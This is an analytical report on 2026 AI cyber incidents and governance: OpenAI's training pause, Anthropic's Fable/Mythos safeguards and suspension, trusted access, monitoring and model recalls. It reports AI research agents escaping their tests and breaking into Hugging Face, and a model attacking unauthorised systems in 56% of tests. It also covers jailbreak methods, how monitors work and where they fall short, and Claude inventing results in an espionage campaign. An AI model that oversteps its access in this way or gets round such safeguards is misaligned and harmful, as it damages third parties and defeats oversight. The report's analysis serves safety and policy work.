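Most of what outsiders know about the May events comes from OpenAI. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, unpaid, to form their own view of the incident. They looked mainly at July 7 to 13, and their remit did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's repairs. OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing story about its training runs, but it could have missed or left out other incidents.

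### What OpenAI stopped, and when

OpenAI's response lasted from the discovery of the incident to the release of its next model, Astra. Its main announcements were *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI shuts down the test involved and cuts its research systems' connections to the outside |
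| July 25 | It stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| August 7 | It announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability for Astra, and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | It reports a two-week stop in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
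| August 28 | It restarts the large run |
| September 1 | It rates Astra Critical, with some small experimental runs still on hold |
| September 3 | It begins releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations |

OpenAI did not publish exact dates for the two-week stop. It placed the stop after the Hugging Face incident and described it in the past tense on August 18, although some news reports that day treated it as about to begin. The slowdown started before the Astra finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

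The pause was partial throughout. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Neither August announcement mentions a stop to pre-training. OpenAI therefore apparently continued pre-training, which even the narrowest kind of halt would stop, while pausing roughly the work that such a halt would allow.

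Meanwhile, OpenAI rebuilt its training systems. It put stronger barriers around any code a model writes and removed many of the routes from its research network to the internet. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at Sol's level or above use tools. Automatic monitors should now raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers.

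These measures were mainly meant to make research safer. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said they were "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again" (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*). OpenAI also wanted more evidence that its models would stay within the limits people set for them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was seeing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning models that act against their developers' intentions (Heath, 2026, *Will Anthropic slow down?*).

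### GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in use

Customers could use Sol throughout the pause, even though it had taken part in the break-in. The incident did not affect the availability of OpenAI's products. On September 1, Seetharaman of Reuters described Sol as the most advanced OpenAI model available to the public.

For the July tests, OpenAI had reduced or removed safeguards that were present in the version customers used. Because Sol was rated High, it needed protection against misuse. OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers checked for cyber abuse, partly by inspecting the model's internal activity. OpenAI also searched past use for signs of abuse and acted against the people responsible.

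None of these layers was complete. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round a model's refusals, Sol refused only 59% of requests, so the classifiers and later checks had to catch the rest. But OpenAI believes that its full set of product safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Its coding tool includes a review system in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead. In early experiments, this system flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI examined.

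If those tests are right, OpenAI was not contradicting itself by selling a model that it did not trust in its own research systems, because customers used the model with safeguards that were off in the laboratory. This reasoning applies better to accidents than to crime, because a criminal may spend weeks looking for a way past the safeguards. The August pause did not limit what such a person could get from Sol with a larger budget or a better scaffold.

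### A halt without a recall

Supporters of a training halt could cite August 2026 as evidence that a halt is useful even when nobody withdraws a deployed model. OpenAI stopped some of the work that had caused a dangerous problem in its research systems, and its customers lost nothing. Withdrawing Sol would not have helped, because the copies that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

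Events in early July also suggest that quick repairs were not enough. OpenAI took an internal service offline on July 5 after discovering that agents had taken control of it. It made repairs over two days and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. On July 8, agents reached the internet again, and the Hugging Face break-in followed. The failure of this short interruption supports the case for stopping until the whole system is properly secured.

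It's harder to show that the longer pause worked. OpenAI has not published a comparison between work that stopped and similar work that continued under the new controls. Better isolation and monitoring might have provided most of the benefit without stopping reinforcement learning. A few weeks without another disclosed break-in would be weak evidence, since OpenAI took much longer than a day to understand the last one.

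Astra's better behaviour is not clear evidence either. OpenAI tested whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack systems it had no permission to touch. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to several long-running research efforts, and many of the methods involved were in development well before the incident. OpenAI also warned in a later update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

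The episode therefore supports the claim that stopping some training can help a developer deal with dangers inside its own laboratory without withdrawing its products. It provides no evidence that doing so would reduce attacks by people using those products. OpenAI wasn't trying to reduce such attacks in August, and people would have continued to misuse Sol at the same rate as before.

### A delay before release

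Others could draw the opposite lesson. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) stresses in its headline that OpenAI released the model "anyway". Astra went to its first customers 27 days after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. The public then got access to a model more capable than Sol, although OpenAI reserved the model's most advanced cyber abilities for a smaller group.

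The 27-day pause could slow the frontier only slightly. AISI estimates that the time horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, which implies growth of about 14% in 27 days. One company's pause would set the whole field back by less than that, because its rivals could keep training.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delay was. The company had not announced a release date before August 7, so 27 days is only the time between two announcements. The large training run that OpenAI held until August 28 was also for future versions of Astra, so holding it slowed the next models more than the one OpenAI was about to release.

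OpenAI also strengthened its research systems and the protections on Astra itself during those weeks, so the pause was not "merely" a delay. If the protections work, a delayed release with them is safer than an immediate release without them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing AI development means that laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than waiting for a fixed period.

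The test of such a pause is whether the developer met those standards, which outsiders could only partly check. Some doubted that the improvements would last. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports experts' fears that Astra's design could make future agents' reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's new system relies partly on reading that reasoning, so a later model whose reasoning is harder to monitor could weaken one of the main protections that the pause produced.

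### Reactions from outside OpenAI

Many security specialists welcomed the pause but thought it too small. Matt Sayar of ArmorCode, a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that slower releases could help avert disaster, but that organisations still had to fix their own systems at machine speed. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, considered OpenAI's effort legitimate. He told Axios that its length and strength would depend partly on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify its models' behaviour.

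Nick Mo, who runs Ridge Security, objected that open-weight models already have similar capabilities and that criminals use versions with the refusals removed. He argued that restricting access for legitimate customers only makes defence harder. AISI measured a lag of several months, which suggests he overstates how close the open models are. His objection also concerns misuse, and OpenAI would still have needed to stop its own agents from attacking other companies even if every criminal already had an open model as good as Astra.

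John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, doubted that AI companies could police themselves. He said they had warned for more than a year that safeguards were needed but had not put them in place, and he called for real oversight and accountability.

The pause gave him some support. OpenAI chose what to stop, decided when its new controls were good enough and restarted the work itself. Its Preparedness Framework required a halt for a Critical model without adequate safeguards, but OpenAI wrote that framework and was rewriting it in August. Axios reports that Anthropic made a similar promise to pause and withdrew it in February 2026. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe.

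A company that pauses alone also bears the financial cost alone. Heath thought the market would probably have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a listed company when it announced the pause. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. On August 14, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. By September 2, Fortune (2026) was reporting recent training pauses at both companies, so OpenAI was not alone for long, but each company set its own terms.

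Altman says the whole field needs shared safety standards and that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wants governments to act instead. He told Axios that people would need "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge of their civilisation (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

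Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. That power could apply to models that have no customers yet. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require developers to report incidents only when they happen outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

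## Restricting and monitoring access to deployed models

OpenAI's August pause did not change what customers could do with Sol. Limiting what they can do requires deployment controls, which set who may use an existing model, for what purposes, and how that use is monitored. Developers can impose these controls on closed models because those models run on the developers' own servers.

### What happens to a request

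The first control is in the model itself, which the developer teaches during post-training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also trained Astra in simulated computer systems, because an agent's actions can do damage even if nothing it writes looks objectionable.

The second control is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's outputs. With Astra, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology. A slower model then reads those conversations and blocks any answer in a forbidden category. For higher-risk uses, another classifier tracks patterns in Astra's internal activity while it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check is complete.

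Astra's restrictions also depend on the user's record. OpenAI can switch the model to a stricter setting for accounts it considers high-risk. In that setting, Astra refuses most dual-use work, which can help either attackers or defenders.

Trusted access reserves a model's strongest cyber abilities for vetted users, who get looser limits after proving who they are and what they intend to do.

### Fable, Mythos and the safety margin

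Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

To decide what Fable should refuse, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories.

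| Category | Examples | What Fable's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
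| Benign | Secure coding, installing updates, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The third row contains most of what Anthropic calls the safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes near the line between what they allow and what they block, so a line drawn exactly where harm begins would let some harmful requests through. Anthropic therefore draws the line earlier and blocks many requests that are probably harmless. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A weak jailbreak may get the model to answer requests in the margin but not dangerous ones.

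The classifiers also block legitimate requests. Suppose one cyber request in 1,000 is malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and 4,995 legitimate ones, or about 50 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Anthropic has not published the real rates, but it says that Fable's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch, and that a classifier it added in June flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When the classifiers block a request to Fable, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

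### How well the safeguards hold

OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on a fixed set of cyber prompts that other AI models had written to get around the safeguards of earlier GPT models. The refusal rate was 91.5% for Astra (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and 59% for Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). Classifiers were switched off, so the test covered only the models' own refusals.

The comparison makes Astra look somewhat better than it is, because the prompts were built to defeat its predecessors. OpenAI partly corrected for this by taking half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in Astra's training. The percentages don't measure how often real criminals succeed, because ordinary users rarely send prompts this carefully designed and criminals also have to get past the other layers.

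Refusals, like other defences, are less effective against an attacker who can retry. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because some prompts never work. OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which the attacker adapts over a conversation and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

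Failed attempts also leave a record that the developer can read, and each retry after a refusal adds to it. The refusal rate therefore matters more when combined with monitoring than by itself.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI expects every model of this kind to have some. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

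Astra's safeguards have done better so far. Four private companies tested them with more information than a customer would have, including which layer had blocked an attempt, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of that search used as much computing as running a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, for about 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years. Few criminals could run a search that large, but they need only one jailbreak that OpenAI missed.

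The evidence on Fable comes mostly from Anthropic. The company says its June classifier blocks one reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. That is a good result, but it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block unknown techniques. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

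### Rating a jailbreak

In that reported jailbreak, Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The jailbreak contributed to a government order that led Anthropic to suspend both models in June. When Anthropic tested weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every one it tried could write the same demonstration. Getting past Fable's safeguards therefore gave an attacker almost nothing beyond what weaker models could provide.

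Developers and governments had no agreed way to express that difference. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with its Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score adds up four ratings:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
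- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

If the first rating is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other ratings. Otherwise, the total of the ratings sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it.

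The scale rates a jailbreak's severity relative to the other tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw found in widely used software and made public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

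This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But if several developers release models with similar abilities and weaknesses, each can point to the others and rate its own jailbreaks as minor, even though attackers' abilities have grown. The developer also has an interest in a low score. An outside body would be a better judge, particularly of the first rating, because that rating depends on how the developer's model compares with its competitors'.

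### Vetted defenders, and the ones left out

In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI announced plans for trusted access because, it argued, no system could guarantee to prevent all cyber misuse without severely harming defensive work. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some general models for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking software fixes. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity and covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems.

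Applicants go through identity checks and agree to use the models only on systems they own or have permission to test. Individuals also need a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account much harder to steal. They can apply only for Blue, because OpenAI reserves Red for approved organisations.

OpenAI measured how often its models completed two kinds of dual-use task with and without Blue.

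| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard → Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard → Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% → 90% | 2.4% → 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% → 66% | 7.4% → 76.9% |

With Blue, both models completed every task in finding, analysing and repairing flaws, but Blue still withholds the most dangerous help. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, on a separate set of advanced requests such as combining several exploits into one attack, Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained for security specialists and offers through Red, completed 95.0%.

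These figures show how much of a model's cyber ability a developer can withhold from ordinary users without changing who has an account. They are also the best evidence for an objection to the whole approach, that restriction denies defenders help they need. A company that finds a possible flaw in its software often needs to know whether anyone could exploit the flaw before interrupting other work to fix it. Under its standard safeguards, Astra completes that check about one time in 40. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models.

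OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues against restricting frontier cyber models to a few approved partners. It says attackers will use whatever tools they can get, while many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the staff to run frontier models for security. It proposes widening access in steps, with stronger vetting, security and monitoring as the models' abilities become more dangerous. Organisations too small to apply could get help from a vetted security company. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes an arrangement in which the approved partner uses the model on its customers' behalf without giving them access.

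OpenAI sells this access, so it has a commercial reason to favour a wide programme. It has also been more cautious in practice than in its argument. The September tests of Astra with Blue were promising, but in November 2026 Blue members still got Astra with standard safeguards, and only Red members got fewer refusals. A defender with Blue had to choose between Astra, which often refused, and a weaker model that helped.

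The reply to the objection is still fairly good. Developers mean to keep allowing most everyday defence, such as installing updates, reading logs and repairing known flaws. Defenders mainly lose help with work that closely resembles an attack, and vetting can restore much of that help for organisations whose name and address can be checked. Vetting does less for a volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone, or for defenders in countries where OpenAI restricts access.

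A criminal who takes over a vetted account inherits its privileges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it against other organisations for about three weeks. Hardware security keys protect a person's login from such theft, but they don't protect an access key stored in a company's software. OpenAI also restricts its most specialised model to requests from network addresses that the customer has registered.

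### What developers and cloud companies can monitor

Classifiers check requests as they arrive. Monitoring also covers a user's past activity, because a series of requests can add up to an attack even if no single one would justify a block. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the process usually starts when the company finds a suspicious pattern through its own tools, partners or public sources. Its investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who it was. Anthropic bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its safeguards.

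Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer does not keep their requests or the model's answers. This protects trade secrets and personal data, but it also removes the records investigators would need to review past use. Customers with Daybreak approval who want zero data retention have to arrange it separately.

Even without such an arrangement, a developer may be unable to link one request to the next. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions outside its user's instructions. Some requests from customers' software arrive with nothing to show which conversation they belong to, so the monitor can check each one but cannot reconstruct the whole task or pause it. A similar problem arises when a business customer serves thousands of people through a single account. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier for each person, so that it can act against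 one user without cutting off the rest.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and these were only the cases with enough detail to study. It had found them through automated safeguards and human investigation. Monitoring therefore catches some malicious users, but nobody knows how many it misses. Banned users may also open another account or move to a different company's model.

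When someone runs a model on rented computers in a data centre, the cloud company may be the only outsider able to notice. Goemans and colleagues consider three checks the company could make: verifying customers' identities, scanning their activity for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual patterns in how much computation they use.

Identity checks, scanning of customers' activity and monitoring of computation patterns all have serious problems. Critics consider identity checks incompatible with privacy rules. Scanning what customers do on rented machines may require new technology for examining data without exposing it, and might be too expensive or unlawful at the necessary scale. Monitoring computation patterns helps only if attacks use unusually large amounts of computation, which looks doubtful now that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. Goemans and colleagues see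 more promise in combining signals, so that a cloud company would inspect records only when a classifier's warning coincided with a jump in computation and the customer had no known legitimate reason for the jump.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented test of monitoring is the campaign that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran using a scaffold it built around Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

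The group did not need a new model or any training. Its scaffold combined a product on general sale with mostly open-source security tools, divided the work among several copies of Claude and tracked progress over several days. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In Goemans and colleagues' terms, outsiders had achieved a systems gain on a deployed model.

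Claude's errors also limited what the operators gained. It often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything.

Anthropic's detection systems flagged the campaign's sustained activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the campaign's full extent, banned accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations. By then the group had already broken into several organisations and taken data, though the monitoring was probably in time to protect some of its other targets. There are signs that the group had also passed its access to other teams, and banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder who is already inside a network. Anthropic's report doesn't include a start date for the campaign, so the detection delay can't be calculated.

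A delay of days matters more as attacks get faster. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes one criminal group that went from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours, and from a small foothold to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ten-day investigation can end a long espionage campaign, but only safeguards that act during the attack can help against a theft that fast.

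Anthropic reports that the 2025 group's method has also spread to every class of attacker it investigates, from state services to lone individuals, and that publicly available software reproduces much of the group's scaffold. This is good evidence for the critics' fourth premise, that people who would misuse a model can elicit its capabilities themselves or copy how others do it.

The same report contains an encouraging result for access limits. In the cyber operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The safeguards and vetting may have worked, but Fable was on public sale for only about nine weeks of those nine months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected. The evidence will be stronger if the finding still holds after a year.

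### Testing a model again after release

The 2025 campaign shows that outsiders can build something a developer's testers didn't have, so safeguards chosen at release may later be too weak for the same model.

Goemans and colleagues respond by changing the question. Instead of trying to establish the most that a model could ever do, developers are increasingly asking what an actor with given resources can elicit in a given time. Written as a condition, a model with weights *w* passes on date *d* if

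C(*w*, *r*, *t*, *d*) < *D*

where C is the highest capability that an actor with resources *r* can get from it within time *t*, using the techniques and prices of that date, and *D* is the level considered dangerous. A halt holds *w* fixed for the newest model. It does nothing to hold *d* fixed, so the left side can keep rising.

The answer also depends on which attacker the testers assume. One test might give a lone criminal $500 and a weekend, and another a state-backed team $1 million and six months. If a model passed the first test but failed the second, the developer could restrict only the uses that the state-backed team would need. Wei and colleagues set limits of this kind when they tested what an attacker with eight hours on one H100 could do to an agent.

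Repeating every test every week would be expensive. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public benchmarks, code repositories and social media for new techniques, share intelligence about attackers, and retest deployed models when something important appears. Forecasts could help estimate the gains from larger token budgets, which follow a fairly regular curve. Gains from new scaffolds are harder to predict, and gains from secret assets are harder still, because a developer can't test a model with a government's private list of software flaws unless the government takes part.

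Re-testing can support tighter limits on a deployed model while the severity scale supports looser ones. As elicitation improves, the model can do more harm in absolute terms. But as rival models improve too, it adds less to what attackers could do anyway, so its jailbreaks are rated less severe. A developer deciding alone will naturally care about how much its model adds, since tightening its own limits may only send attackers to other models. A government that can set limits for every developer at once has more reason to care about the absolute harm.

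A developer can respond to a failed re-test without withdrawing the model. OpenAI lists smaller steps it can take after launch, including stricter blocking, lower usage quotas, repeat identity checks and moving accounts to a lower tier.

### Which gains access limits block

Access limits can completely block an elicitation gain when the attacker needs the developer's cooperation. Fine-tuning a closed model is the clearest case, because it happens on the developer's servers. The developer can refuse the training data, test the result or not offer the service. Access to specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber also requires the developer's approval, which an outsider cannot bypass by spending more on tokens.

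Larger token budgets are harder to block. A developer can set quotas, but a quota low enough to prevent a $168 run would probably also stop many programmers from doing a day's work. Attackers can also spread their use over several accounts. Quotas therefore mostly add cost and delay, which gives the developer more time to detect misuse through monitoring.

Developers have partial control over scaffolds. A developer can't remove one from an attacker's computer, but it can refuse the steps that the scaffold sends to the model. If the attack depends on a refused step, the attacker has to complete it with their own skill or a different model. OpenAI believes that malicious users already work across several models, accounts and companies, so a block by one developer often only makes the step slower or less reliable.

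Restricting access to the strongest models affects an outside attacker much as a halt would. An attacker who can't get dangerous help from Fable or Astra has to use an older or weaker model and make up the difference through elicitation. By the earlier estimates, that would make searching for software flaws more expensive and might make a long intrusion into a hardened network infeasible. But vetted defenders keep the stronger model, which a halt alone would not have given them.

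Someone could also try to copy the restricted ability. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of a Fable- or Mythos-class model, in which someone illicitly distilled it into another model. Blocking cyber requests should keep the most dangerous answers out of such a copy, but it can't keep out the general programming and planning skills that cyber work also depends on. If the copy ends up on private machines, its owner can add a scaffold, raise the token budget and fine-tune it without sending the original developer another request.

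## Recalling deployed models, and copies that cannot be recalled

If restrictions on a deployed model prove too weak, the developer can recall the model. Unlike a halt on training, a recall removes capability that people already have, but it works only on copies the developer still controls.

### How a recall differs from smaller measures

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed that developers prepare to restrict or withdraw models after release. Most earlier work had focused on testing models before release. The proposed measures range from banning one user to destroying the model.

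| Measure | What the developer does | What users keep |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Bans some users, or admits only approved ones | Approved users keep the full model |
| Throttling | Caps requests per hour or the number of users | The full model, at a lower volume |
| Capability limits | Filters answers, shortens the model's memory or stops fine-tuning | A weaker version |
| Limits on use | Forbids certain applications or cuts off outside tools | The model for other purposes |
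| Shutdown | Takes the model off the market, switches it off or deletes it | Nothing |

Only a shutdown amounts to a recall. A rollback replaces the current model with an earlier version, so users lose the newest abilities but keep a working service. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may have to pull earlier versions too if it is unclear whether a rollback would solve the problem. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act also separates recall from withdrawal (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). Withdrawal keeps an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall takes back or disables a system that organisations already have.

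A model may need such measures because testers missed a danger or because people have since found ways to get more out of it. Critics of a training-only halt expect the second. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of requests customers can make per hour. Agents that used to stall become useful, and some users use them to destabilise a government and steal trade secrets. The company avoids a recall by restoring the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services.

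Another of their cases does end in a recall. Attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a stronger closed model faster than its developer can repair them. The developer withdraws the closed model even from trusted customers, because attackers might take over those customers' accounts.

Recalls are easiest when a model is new. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many people had built anything on them. Learning how to draw out a model's full capabilities takes longer. Better scaffolds may make a model dangerous only after thousands of businesses depend on it, when a recall would be most disruptive.

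### The suspension of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

The order concerned foreign users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone worldwide. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

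On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), but Fable stayed offline. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

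### The government's reasons

The administration feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use the abilities it shared with Mythos. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and turned to export law only after the company refused. In his view, the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

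Jeffrey Kessler defended the order before a House committee in July. He runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, but insisted that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reports. He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of Commerce, carries out such evaluations.

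There is a reasonable case for suspending a model before all the evidence is available, because attackers can start using it as soon as it goes on general sale, and a government can lift a suspension later but can't undo an intrusion.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private companies and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also required 30 days' retention of customers' data so it could investigate attacks.

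Anthropic's broader objection was to the standard for a recall. It believes that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so if one such jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, nearly all new releases would stop. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

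Anthropic had a strong financial interest in calling the jailbreak minor. Its first account, published on June 12, was less complete than its second. It described a small number of minor, already known flaws but did not mention the exploit code that Fable had also written. Still, if Anthropic is right that CAISI rated both the old and the new safeguards highly, the government ordered a suspension over safeguards that its own testers considered strong.

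Some observers suspected another motive. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Leaving those models out would be strange if cyber abilities were the only concern, although a jailbreak of one model does not prove that others are as easy to misuse.

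The dispute ended after Anthropic repaired the fault with a new classifier, which is a capability limit in O'Brien and colleagues' terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. According to Sacks, officials had wanted a repair from the start. Anthropic maintained that the fault never justified withdrawing the model while it worked on the repair.

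### What substitutes leave for a recall to remove

Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could identify the same flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. The June order covered none of these weaker models, which included Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Recalling one model therefore removes only what its substitutes lack. Let C(m) be the capability an attacker can get from model m, after allowing for safeguards and for the attacker's skill and budget. The recall reduces the attacker's capability by:

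C(recalled model) − highest C among the models still available

If the difference is zero or negative, the attacker loses nothing. For the tasks in Amazon's report, it was about zero. It would have been much larger for a jailbreak that gave access to all of Mythos 5's capabilities, because Anthropic described that model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. In effect, the June recall guarded against a more serious jailbreak that nobody had reported. Its value depended on how likely such a jailbreak was to appear before Anthropic could repair the safeguards.

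The difference shrinks when another company releases a comparable model, and when attackers get more out of the models that remain. It also varies between groups of users. Vetted defenders had Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, so they lost abilities that an ordinary criminal with a Fable account could not easily get. For these defenders, the recall removed much more than the flaws in Amazon's report.

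### Export law and the power to order a recall

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The June letter was broader than any earlier one.

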